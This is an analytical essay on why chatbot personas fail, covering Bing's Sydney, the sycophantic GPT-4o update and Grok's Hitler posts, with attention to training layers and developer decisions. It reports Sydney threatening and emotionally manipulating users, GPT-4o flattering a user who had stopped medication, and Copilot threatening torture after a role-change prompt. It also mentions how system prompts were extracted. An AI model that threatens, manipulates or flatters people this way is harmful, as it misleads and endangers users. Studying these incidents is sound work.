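# Do chatbot persona incidents show fragile character training or deliberate developer steering?

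## How a chatbot gets its character, and the two explanations of why it goes wrong

A chatbot's persona is the character, tone and values it shows consistently across conversations. Developers put a lot of work into personas, partly because people choose between chatbots by persona. But between 2023 and 2025, three widely used chatbots behaved in ways their makers disowned.

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, whose internal codename was Sydney, threatened several users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model, found that the new version flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler.

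A change of tone alone would not count as a failure of persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends but keeps the same values. In all three episodes, the values seemed to change.

There are two common explanations for why a chatbot's persona goes wrong. The fragility explanation is that trained personas are easy to displace and developers cannot predict when this will happen. The steering explanation is that the behaviour followed predictably from what developers or owners chose to reward, instruct the chatbot to do, or rush. Judging between them requires knowing something about where a persona comes from.

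### The layers that set a persona

Every chatbot starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text. A base model has no settled manner of its own. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions tend to come in lists (Understanding AI, *The many masks LLMs wear*). The same article reports that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 identified one of the writer's colleagues from 143 words of the colleague's recent article. Predicting a text well depends on working out who is writing it, so *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to model the psychology of every character in a story, including real people, invented people and fictional robots.

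Pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, is the slowest layer to change, taking months by OpenAI's account. The developer runs it and selects the text, but other people wrote most of that text. The company selling the chatbot may not have trained the base model. Microsoft, for example, built the Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. After the Hitler posts, Musk blamed this layer for the difficulty of correcting Grok. In a post that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its instructions, but "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He hoped the next base model would be better.

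Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on example answers written by people or other models. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, needed only "a few tens of thousands of examples", according to the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike in Fortune (2022). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank answers and trained the model on their rankings.

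Developers now combine several reward signals. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the company's published rules and whether users like the answer, and says that the weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. Suppose an honest answer scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If accuracy carries 80 percent of the weight and approval 20 percent, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 8.2 to 6.6. If the two signals are weighted equally, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 7.5 to 7.0, and the model learns to flatter even though the rules and the individual scores are the same.

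Changing a chatbot through post-training takes weeks to months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, roughly one every ten weeks. Reverting an update is faster because the earlier version still exists; in April 2025 it took OpenAI about 24 hours. The developer's staff control post-training, but users who click a thumbs-up also influence it slightly if the developer uses those clicks in the reward.

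Some post-training is meant to shape personality. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, added such a stage for its Claude 3 models in 2024 and called it character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* and described the subject as "effectively unstudied in the academic literature". In *Lecture 13*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert still calls it largely unexplored in public as of mid-2026. This makes incidents hard to explain from outside, because outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of the training that does most to form the character. Developers can also change a model's character without intending to. Maiya told Understanding AI that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training": a model trained only on mathematics probably picks up something of the type of person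 who is good at mathematics.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It is separate from the model, so a developer can edit it in minutes without any retraining. Whoever runs the product controls the system prompt. OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o this way, releasing new instructions late on a Sunday night before starting the full withdrawal on Monday. Lambert ranks prompting as the way of changing a model's behaviour that takes the least effort and has the least effect. He says it "gets shockingly far" but is not stable.

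*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose early training text portrayed AI in different ways, scoring each on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Post-training removed most of the differences, and a system prompt describing a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" lowered all three traits further. This suggests that the later layers can largely override the earlier ones, which makes the problem Musk complained about look less inevitable. But a personality evaluation is an easy test, and nobody in this one was trying to bait the model.

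The last layer is the text that enters during use: the user's messages, search results, other people's posts, notes that the chatbot has stored about the user, and the conversation so far. The model takes this text as input together with the system prompt, and the text changes with every message. Users control much of it, and strangers control some of the rest. In February 2024, a single leading question made Microsoft's Copilot threaten people with torture. The user had pretended that Copilot had been renamed SupremacyAGI and could demand worship. Understanding AI explains that once a chatbot has given one answer out of character, that answer becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a second lapse becomes more likely. Developers cannot write this layer, but they can limit its length, as Microsoft did in February 2023 when it capped Bing conversations at five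 turns.

### The two explanations at their strongest

The case for fragility starts with the many characters a base model can play. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it, but the others remain in the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three openly available models strayed from their default character and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to it. Emotional conversations and conversations about the model's own nature could draw the models away from that character, even when the user wasn't trying to trick them.

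The assistant character may be less coherent than it looks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the possibility that post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers, in which case it could be a patchwork with values that nobody chose. Models can also pick up traits that would be hard for a developer to predict. In the experiments of *Story Imprinting* (2026), they absorbed arbitrary quirks from human characters in their training stories, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. OpenAI has said the process is more like training a dog than ordinary programming, and has conceded that the result sometimes falls short of what it intended.

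On this view, the technology is the likely cause, because Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI share it despite differing in their products, politics and attitude to risk. Even careful developers should therefore expect incidents.

But these companies were also all competing for users, and each had launched or changed something shortly before the trouble began. The steering explanation builds on this, and its best evidence is that the failures tended to go in the direction the developers were pushing. GPT-4o became flattering after OpenAI began to reward thumbs-up clicks. Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that, over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok's posts then moved in that direction. If personas failed at random, some failures should go against what the developers encouraged. Sydney fits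 this pattern worst, since no one is known to have asked for threats or rewarded them, so the steering explanation has to attribute that failure to the company's haste.

The strong form of the steering explanation requires only that a competent person who knew about the change, and what the field knew at the time, would have expected roughly this kind of trouble. It can hold even if no one at xAI wanted the chatbot to praise Hitler.

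The two explanations can both be true of a single incident, and a loosely held persona is presumably easier to steer. They differ on whether developers could have foreseen the failure. Better science is the remedy for failures they could not have foreseen, while preventing foreseeable ones depends on who can approve a launch and what can stop it.

### Three things that "deliberate" can mean

Arguments about these incidents often stall because the word "deliberate" covers three different situations.

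The developer may have wanted the behaviour, just as a shopkeeper who plays opera at the door to drive off loitering teenagers wants them to leave.

Or the developer may have gone ahead despite a warning, which makes the failure an accepted risk. For example, a café owner might plug in a second oven after an electrician tells her the wiring can't handle it. If the lights go out, she didn't want that to happen, but she knew it could.

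Or the developer may have made a change on purpose without expecting what it led to, like someone who hangs up a bird feeder for finches and also attracts rats.

When a company says it never intended a behaviour, that rules out only the first of these, because the company may still have ignored a warning. The bird feeder is hard to classify because someone made a choice and the result surprised them, so both explanations fit. But they would have heard about the rats if they had asked a neighbour with a feeder. A developer may likewise be surprised because of the limits of the science, or because they didn't ask.

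### Questions that separate the explanations

There is no agreed test for sorting such incidents, so the five questions below are only a way to organize the evidence. Each is worded so that a yes counts towards steering.

If the instructions or the reward signal called for something like the behaviour, the simplest explanation is that training and prompting worked. If nothing called for it, the behaviour must have come from something the developer was not directing, as the fragility explanation says. Lambert points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, lets outsiders tell an intended behaviour from a bug. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. This is evidence that OpenAI did not want a flatterer, but it is weak evidence because, as Lambert also says,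 a specification is only as good as the effort spent on making the model follow it.

If someone warned of the result beforehand, then at least one person could foresee it, and the incident counts as an accepted risk rather than a side effect. A specific warning is much stronger evidence of this than a vague one. Before the GPT-4o launch, some of OpenAI's testers gave a vague warning that the model "felt" slightly off. The absence of a warning is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that no one had looked. OpenAI's launch checks, for example, did not include a test for sycophancy.

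If the behaviour stops when the instruction or reward is removed, the cause was something a person had added. Behaviour that persists after the removal has a cause in a deeper layer. Companies in a crisis rarely run this experiment cleanly. When OpenAI returned to the earlier GPT-4o, it undid changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data at the same time. xAI deleted the old instructions and also "refactored the entire system", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Both companies had good reason to fix everything at once, but doing so left it partly unclear which change mattered.

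If the same pressure produces the same behaviour in different companies' models, developers can plan for it, and ignorance becomes a weaker excuse. For comparison, Meta entered private versions of its Llama 4 model in LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* examined a version that was chatty and flattering, used many emoji, and won a vote with a riddle that made no sense. This supports the steering explanation only to the extent that developers knew about the pattern beforehand. If the same behaviour also appears in models that were under no such pressure, the evidence shifts towards fragility.

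The hardest of the five questions is whether the result was in proportion to the change, because proportion involves both size and kind. If more reward for approval leads to more flattery, the result is proportionate in kind, even if the amount surprised everyone. But if an instruction to be politically incorrect leads to praise of Hitler, the behaviour is in the direction of the instruction and goes far beyond it. The length of an edit is a poor guide, since one line in a system prompt applies to every conversation. It is better to compare what happened with what a sensible person would have predicted on reading that line. Where a developer asked for something in that direction and got far more than the request would lead anyone to expect, the request explains the direction of the persona's change, but we need fragility to explain its extent.

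## Sydney: a hurried launch and an unfinished persona

Microsoft tested a chatbot called Sydney on the public long before the launch that made it famous, but its accounts of when the tests began differ. A spokesperson told Semafor that they started in India in late 2020. The company told Futurism only that they began "more than a year ago". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year", mostly India and Indonesia.

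Some of the confusion probably comes from the name, because Sydney was a product and Microsoft changed the model it ran on. According to Parakhin, the earliest version ran on Turing-Megatron, an older language model Microsoft had helped build, while the version launched in 2023 ran on "the best model OpenAI has produced to date". People could therefore give different start dates for Sydney and all be right.

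On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. The chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned that a report might follow, it replied that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), writing in Fortune, could not authenticate the replies but noted how much they resembled what users saw the following February. The programmer Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted more of them, including "I am perfect and superior. I am enlightened and transcendent." In an exchange dated 5 December in the same forum thread, a user told the chatbot that Elon Musk now owned Twitter. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran the company and accused the user of spreading disinformation.

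Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview. O'Donnell's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine 'confusion'* describes how a user named Marvin von Hagen soon got the chatbot to reveal the name Sydney and what appeared to be its confidential rules. By 15 February the chatbot had written "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", which Willison (2023) used as a headline in *Bing*. It was also hostile to journalists. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* lists a tweet expressing concern for the "virtual safety" of the reporter Benj Edwards and a Futurism headline about an "unhinged rage".

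The best-known case involves Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, who talked to the chatbot for about two hours. It told him that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was "not happily married". O'Donnell adds that it told Roose "I want to be alive" and described violent fantasies. Mollman (2023) reported in an earlier article that Roose came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". His account, published on 16 February, reached the front page of the Times.

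Microsoft blamed long conversations in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week, writing that Bing could go astray in sessions of 15 or more questions. It said that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. According to Microsoft, the mirroring took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it, and 71 percent of users were giving the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up.

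Parakhin explained more specifically that in a long exchange the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern of the conversation. If someone was arguing, he wrote, "most likely it will continue". After enough rude messages, he said, the model began to predict the user's next message instead of replying.

Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and users at 50 turns a day. Parakhin called this "Not the best way—just the fastest." If each turn carried a hypothetical 2 percent chance of the chatbot slipping out of character, a five-turn conversation would go wrong about 10 percent of the time and a thirty-turn conversation about 45 percent. The real gap was probably wider, since one lapse makes the next more likely. The cap did not change the model itself. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, so users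 lost the easiest ways of reaching the character at about the same time as they lost long conversations.

### What Microsoft had been told

Eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India discovered one of these problems outside the lab and told Microsoft about it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later told Roose, perhaps correctly, that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

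Parakhin was wrong when he wrote that the year of testing had brought "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Gupta had complained, and Semafor quotes a second user who wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

It was probably an honest mistake, though. The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know what the chatbot was and asked whether this was "a Bing issue". The thread shows that Microsoft could have known about the problem, but nothing suggests that the complaint reached anyone who could have delayed the launch. Parakhin also said that most conversations lasted only one to three turns, so few testers would have talked long enough to see Sydney's worst behavior. A year with few complaints from these testers is weak evidence that the chatbot was safe,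 but Microsoft seems to have treated it as strong evidence.

Microsoft's decision to launch despite OpenAI's warning is harder to excuse. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI urged Microsoft early in 2023 to move more slowly. People familiar with the companies' relationship told the Journal that OpenAI had warned about the risk of launching a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without training it further. OpenAI said it would take time to minimize "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

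The people who had built the model warned that it had too little training and needed more. The word "bizarre" was vague, and Microsoft could have heard it without imagining that its search engine would threaten people. Still, if the Journal's unnamed sources are right, Microsoft accepted a risk when it launched.

There may also have been an earlier warning. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) relays a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without waiting for clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied to the New York Times that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review models before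 their first release, and applied them to GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the review came after the Indian test and before the worldwide launch.

Microsoft also had its own experience to learn from. In 2016 it released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and withdrew it in less than a day, after Tay began using racist slurs. Semafor seems right that executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but should have known that chatbots tend to behave badly when users provoke them.

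Microsoft's defence was that only the public could find such faults. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that February. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark as an example of testing "in the wild". Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* says the company learned more from the first two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab. This defence has some merit. Microsoft had also prepared a good deal, and its president, Brad Smith, described researchers, policy experts and engineers working together on the potential harms. But a company that relies on the public to find faults accepts that the public will be exposed to them. It also has a duty to read the complaints, which Microsoft had not done well in November 2022.

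The Journal's reporting suggests why Microsoft was in a hurry. OpenAI had given the company only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's release, and Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

### Did Microsoft skip the character training?

Soon after the launch, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed a now widely known explanation for why Sydney behaved differently from ChatGPT, even though both were built on OpenAI models. Branwen suggested that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, without RLHF.

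A model trained on sample dialogues learns to continue conversations like the ones in the samples, few of which go wrong and then recover. Once it makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation its training rarely covered, and it often predicts more of the same. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, including bad ones, so it gets some practice at recovering. In Branwen's description, ChatGPT tended to snap out of a lapse, while Sydney grew wilder with each turn.

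Much of the evidence is circumstantial. Sydney repeated itself in the way base models do. Bing also launched only ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. RLHF needs a large stock of human ratings and is notoriously hard to get working, so an engineer on that schedule would be sensible to avoid it. Microsoft may have had about six months, because OpenAI had shown it the new model in the summer of 2022, but Branwen still considers that too short.

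Branwen also relies on a talk by Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for the model at Microsoft. Her team had the model play a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing. The team then had the model label the results, using guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists, and looked for gaps in the safeguards. Bird described this safety work at some length and spoke of improving the model "through fine-tuning", but she never mentioned reinforcement learning.

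This is an argument from silence, and "fine-tuning" can include RLHF. Bird's talk is better evidence of what Microsoft was looking for. Her main example was a user who wants help planning an attack on a school. A team that searches for dangerous instructions can work well and still miss a chatbot that sulks, flatters or threatens, particularly if the problem builds up over twenty messages and no single one looks terrible. Parakhin conceded that the method had another weakness, because the model Microsoft used to attack Bing was "very nice by default" and less inventive than real users.

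Parakhin's posts are more direct evidence. On 1 March 2023, as Microsoft was giving users a choice between a creative and a precise Bing, someone asked him what the switch changed. He listed several things, "including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen reasonably infers that the earlier Bing may have had no RLHF, but Parakhin's wording would also fit if Microsoft had used RLHF from the start and was now using it differently.

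Branwen later added a note saying the hypothesis had been confirmed, but only the part about which model Bing used has been. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the new Bing in the previous five weeks had already tried "an early version" of it, as GeekWire reported. As evidence for how Microsoft trained the model, Branwen cites the Wall Street Journal's report of OpenAI's warning, but the Journal's sources complained of too little training without specifying which kind was missing.

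One later account contradicts the hypothesis. In late 2023, Charles Duhigg reported in the New Yorker, with a good deal of help from Microsoft executives, that the company had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4 and that hundreds of workers around the world had judged the answers. Branwen suspects that the executives were describing work done after Sydney's outbursts. Duhigg's account doesn't rule this out, and no one has produced a dated document that would settle the question.

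The claim that Sydney had no RLHF at all is plausible but unproven. The weaker claim, that Microsoft launched Sydney before its training was finished, has much better support and is nearly enough for judging the fragility explanation. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about six months refining it with human feedback before releasing it. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, later said that before this refinement the model "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror" and could encourage a user who was considering self-harm. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, recalled it giving manipulative advice on how to get someone to go on a date. Training on human ratings then removed some of this behavior.

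Because Sydney launched before its persona was finished, its failures are better evidence about the decision to launch early than about how well a finished character holds. They do show how a capable model may behave when its character is still underdeveloped, and that several more months of work were worth having.

### Why it was hostile

Haste explains why Microsoft released an unfinished persona, but not why that persona was rude and made threats. An undertrained search assistant could simply have been inaccurate. Bing was inaccurate too, and in the first week Microsoft admitted it had trouble with live sports scores. Gupta's complaint came a week before ChatGPT launched, so the race that ChatGPT set off cannot have made Sydney rude; at most, it left Microsoft less time to notice the problem.

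Branwen's main explanation is the dialogue data. Microsoft had been building chatbots for years, including Xiaoice, which was very popular with young people in China for casual chat. If engineers added the new model to that older work, they may have trained it on old chatbot conversations full of emoji, teasing and emotional pressure. The model would still answer normal questions normally, but if a user drifted towards intimacy or a quarrel, it would respond as such conversations usually continued in the data. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one accounts for the love as well as the anger, but no one outside Microsoft knows what was in the data.

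Press coverage of Sydney probably made its behavior worse, but it can't be the origin, because the behavior had already appeared in November 2022, when there were no such articles to find. Bing could search the web, so once newspapers had described a vengeful chatbot named Sydney, a user's question about Sydney could bring up those descriptions and give the model a character to play. By 16 February Bing was retrieving Branwen's comments about it. This loop may also help to explain the hostility to journalists.

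The system prompt may also have contributed to Sydney's behavior. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, regard the persona as an accident, which they attribute to a long and strange system prompt, probably combined with imperfect training and a badly chosen sampling method (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities). The leaked prompt described the model as "Bing Search", not an assistant, and forbade it to disclose the name Sydney. In hindsight, telling the model that it isn't an assistant seems unwise if post-training works by selecting the character of an assistant. The secrecy rule also seems unwise, because it gives the model some reason to treat a curious user as an opponent, which would fit the case of von Hagen.

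Parakhin dismissed the leaked prompts as fake, saying the real one would have contained sample exchanges. He may have meant they were incomplete. One user extracted the text many times and found it changed when Microsoft updated Bing, so parts of it are probably genuine. Even so, the prompt's rules about secrecy do not explain Gupta's quarrel, which started with an unflattering comparison to another robot.

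The remaining explanation is the mirroring that Microsoft itself described. It requires no special data or odd prompt, and it matches what Willner said about early GPT-4. It also fits the quarrels, since Gupta was threatening to report the chatbot and the user of 5 December was correcting it. But if Sydney was only mirroring users, its tone should have roughly matched theirs. Gupta's complaint was mild next to "irrelevant and doomed", and there is no sign that Roose made romantic advances. Mirroring may explain how a quarrel started, but something else has to explain why Sydney took it so far.

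Microsoft could say which model Gupta was talking to, but it has not done so publicly. It described Sydney as a feature "based on earlier models". If one of those models produced the insults and GPT-4 later produced very similar ones, the cause was probably something the two had in common, such as Microsoft's dialogue data or its prompt. If the model was GPT-4, which the New Yorker's reporting makes possible, then Gupta's complaint was about an early form of the product that Microsoft launched in February.

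Under any of these answers, nobody at Microsoft asked for hostility, but Microsoft chose the dialogue data and the prompt, and decided to let the model read the live web. A cautious engineer in 2022 might have predicted that a chatbot built this way would sometimes be odd or argumentative, but would have been much less likely to predict that it would declare its love to a married journalist. Deliberate steering is a good explanation for the timing of the launch but a poor one for the chatbot's character.

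### Sydney in later models

Microsoft changed Bing within weeks so that users could no longer call up Sydney. By then transcripts and articles about it were all over the web, where developers collect training text. Branwen predicted at the time that any future model trained on this text would contain a Sydney that users could call up.

Milička and Bednářová have since built a collection of texts that bears on the prediction. They ran 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta with each of three system prompts. One was empty, to show the model's default character. Another was the full leaked Bing prompt. The third was just "You are Sydney", which would work only if the model had already picked up some idea of Sydney from its training text.

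Each model then had to write long fairy tales for a child, each about two animals and with a hidden meaning. The researchers chose seven animals, which make 21 pairs, and six topics, including the coexistence of humans and AI and the model's own "situation". With twelve models and three prompts, this came to 4,536 texts and about six million words.

The full Bing prompt did not bring the old Sydney back. It made the stories shorter and led some models to refuse requests, including Claude 3 Opus, which refused 59 of its 126, and GPT-4o, which refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the story. Milička and Bednářová had not expected a faithful revival, since the versions of the models that Microsoft used are no longer available. This limits what anyone can now learn about the prompt's role in the original episode.

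Sydney often strung together short sentences of the same shape, as in the tirade that Gupta posted. Milička and Bednářová call this manner "Binglish" and think the faulty sampling method probably caused it in 2023. With the three-word prompt, they found it again in stories by large current models that do not have the fault. In one by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a character admits, "I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake. I need help." Another character then makes a matching list of confessions. If a sampling fault produced the habit in Sydney, the newer models must have got it from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is text by and about Sydney.

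The evidence is thin. Milička and Bednářová give this as an example and do not count how often the habit appears under each prompt, so the model might write this way even when nobody has mentioned Sydney. They do not measure hostility or how closely any of the texts resemble the original, and a bedtime story about a turtle and a hedgehog is unlikely to contain threats. They also leave open whether the two versions of Sydney resemble each other more than either resembles the default character.

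The collection does support the idea that a persona can outlast its original product, at least as a style that a later model adopts on request. None of the models became Sydney without being asked, which would have been more worrying. Still, their developers did not choose to include Sydney. It came from the web, because another company had launched a chatbot too early.

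## The GPT-4o update: what OpenAI changed and what it had been told

OpenAI intended to change GPT-4o's personality, whereas Microsoft did not intend its search engine to be hostile. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted at the end of April 2025, says the update was meant to make the model feel "more intuitive and effective". The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials from US government agencies, describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

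OpenAI explained itself in that post and in a longer one on 2 May. In November 2025 the New York Times published a fuller account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

### How OpenAI chose the update

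For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them into one model. In spring 2025 its engineers made many versions, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested those, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of users on the old one.

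Staff called the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it every day.

By then OpenAI cared a good deal about whether people came back. In early 2023 it had hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defends the measure, saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. No doubt many do, but people also return to a friend who always takes their side, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

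The A/B test was an especially poor check on HH. The new reward for thumbs-up clicks had already pushed the model towards answers that users liked, and OpenAI then tested whether users liked the model. A good result could not show whether the training had pushed it too far in that direction.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also talks to each new model before release in what the company calls a vibe check. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so it was unlikely to object to a model merely for being friendly.

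But OpenAI's launch checks did not measure sycophancy, so the team had no number to weigh against the A/B result. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was developing its own tests and researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not added any of this work to its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch, much like Microsoft's for Bing, focused mostly on harm by malicious users, not on users who wanted praise for a bad idea.

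Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the launch, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time on the existing tests would probably not have caught the flattery, since none of them covered it.

OpenAI decided to launch the update, which had done well on the company's measurements, even though some of its testers had a bad feeling about it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "Improved both intelligence and personality."

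Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

### The rule that HH broke

OpenAI had already published a rule against flattery in its Model Spec, which says "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Georgetown Law quotes another passage, which says that users who ask for criticism of their work should get a firm sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

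Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, saw this as a failure of control. Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) quotes him calling it concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". His view is close to the fragility explanation, in which a developer writes down the character it wants, trains a model, and gets something else.

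OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, but it had also trained the model on a reward that encouraged it. By the company's own account, the changes in the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The rule failed because OpenAI had weakened the training that supported it.

OpenAI's rule that its models should not flatter people also makes it harder for the company to claim that it didn't foresee the problem. Microsoft, by contrast, could say that it had never imagined a search engine declaring its love to a journalist.

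### A rollback to GG

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI introduced a new system prompt as a stopgap. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change. According to Goldman, the old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new prompt told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

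OpenAI has not confirmed the leak, but one of its model designers, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In its longer post, OpenAI mentions the prompt only as part of the repair. If McLaughlin was right, some of the flattery came from an instruction that someone at the company had written and that the company could change in an evening. Adler doubted that a new prompt would be enough. He said that telling a model not to be sycophantic might teach it to avoid sycophancy only "when it'll be obvious".

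On Monday OpenAI began to replace HH with GG, which it had first released in late March. In its first post, the company called GG "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". But Altman, its chief executive, had just written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was the update before HH, so his complaint also covered the version OpenAI restored.

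Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the reason was that GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

The decision had some merit. GG may well have been more balanced than HH and still too flattering, and going back one version is the obvious response in an emergency. Altman's remark was a casual post, not a measurement, and OpenAI has not published scores that would allow a comparison of the two versions. But the emergency lasted only days, and GPT-4o stayed the default model until August.

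If GG was already sycophantic, the new reward signal from thumbs-up clicks in HH worsened an existing tendency rather than creating it. In that case, something earlier in training must also have encouraged sycophancy. It may have been clicks used in another way, since OpenAI wrote that it already used such feedback to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec.

HH was public for less than a week, which is too short to account for most of the harm that people have blamed on ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Many of the conversations ran for weeks or months, through the spring and summer of 2025. The reporters' count does not establish that the chatbot caused each crisis, but anyone who thinks it caused many of them also has to consider the versions before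 and after HH.

### Where the two accounts disagree

OpenAI and the Times agree on most of the facts. Users liked HH, the version of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released, but some testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and followed the users' preference. It called this "the wrong call", conceding more than Microsoft did about Sydney.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together made the model sycophantic. It added that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a slightly different account, in which the staff who investigated that Monday found a single cause, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

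Both could be right, since the effect of one reward signal depends on the others it is combined with. An unexpected interaction between signals would help explain why HH flattered people so much, but some flattery was predictable from what OpenAI had added to the reward.

The more important disagreement is over whether OpenAI had been warned about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Times's sources say that the Model Behavior team had a Slack channel about sycophancy.

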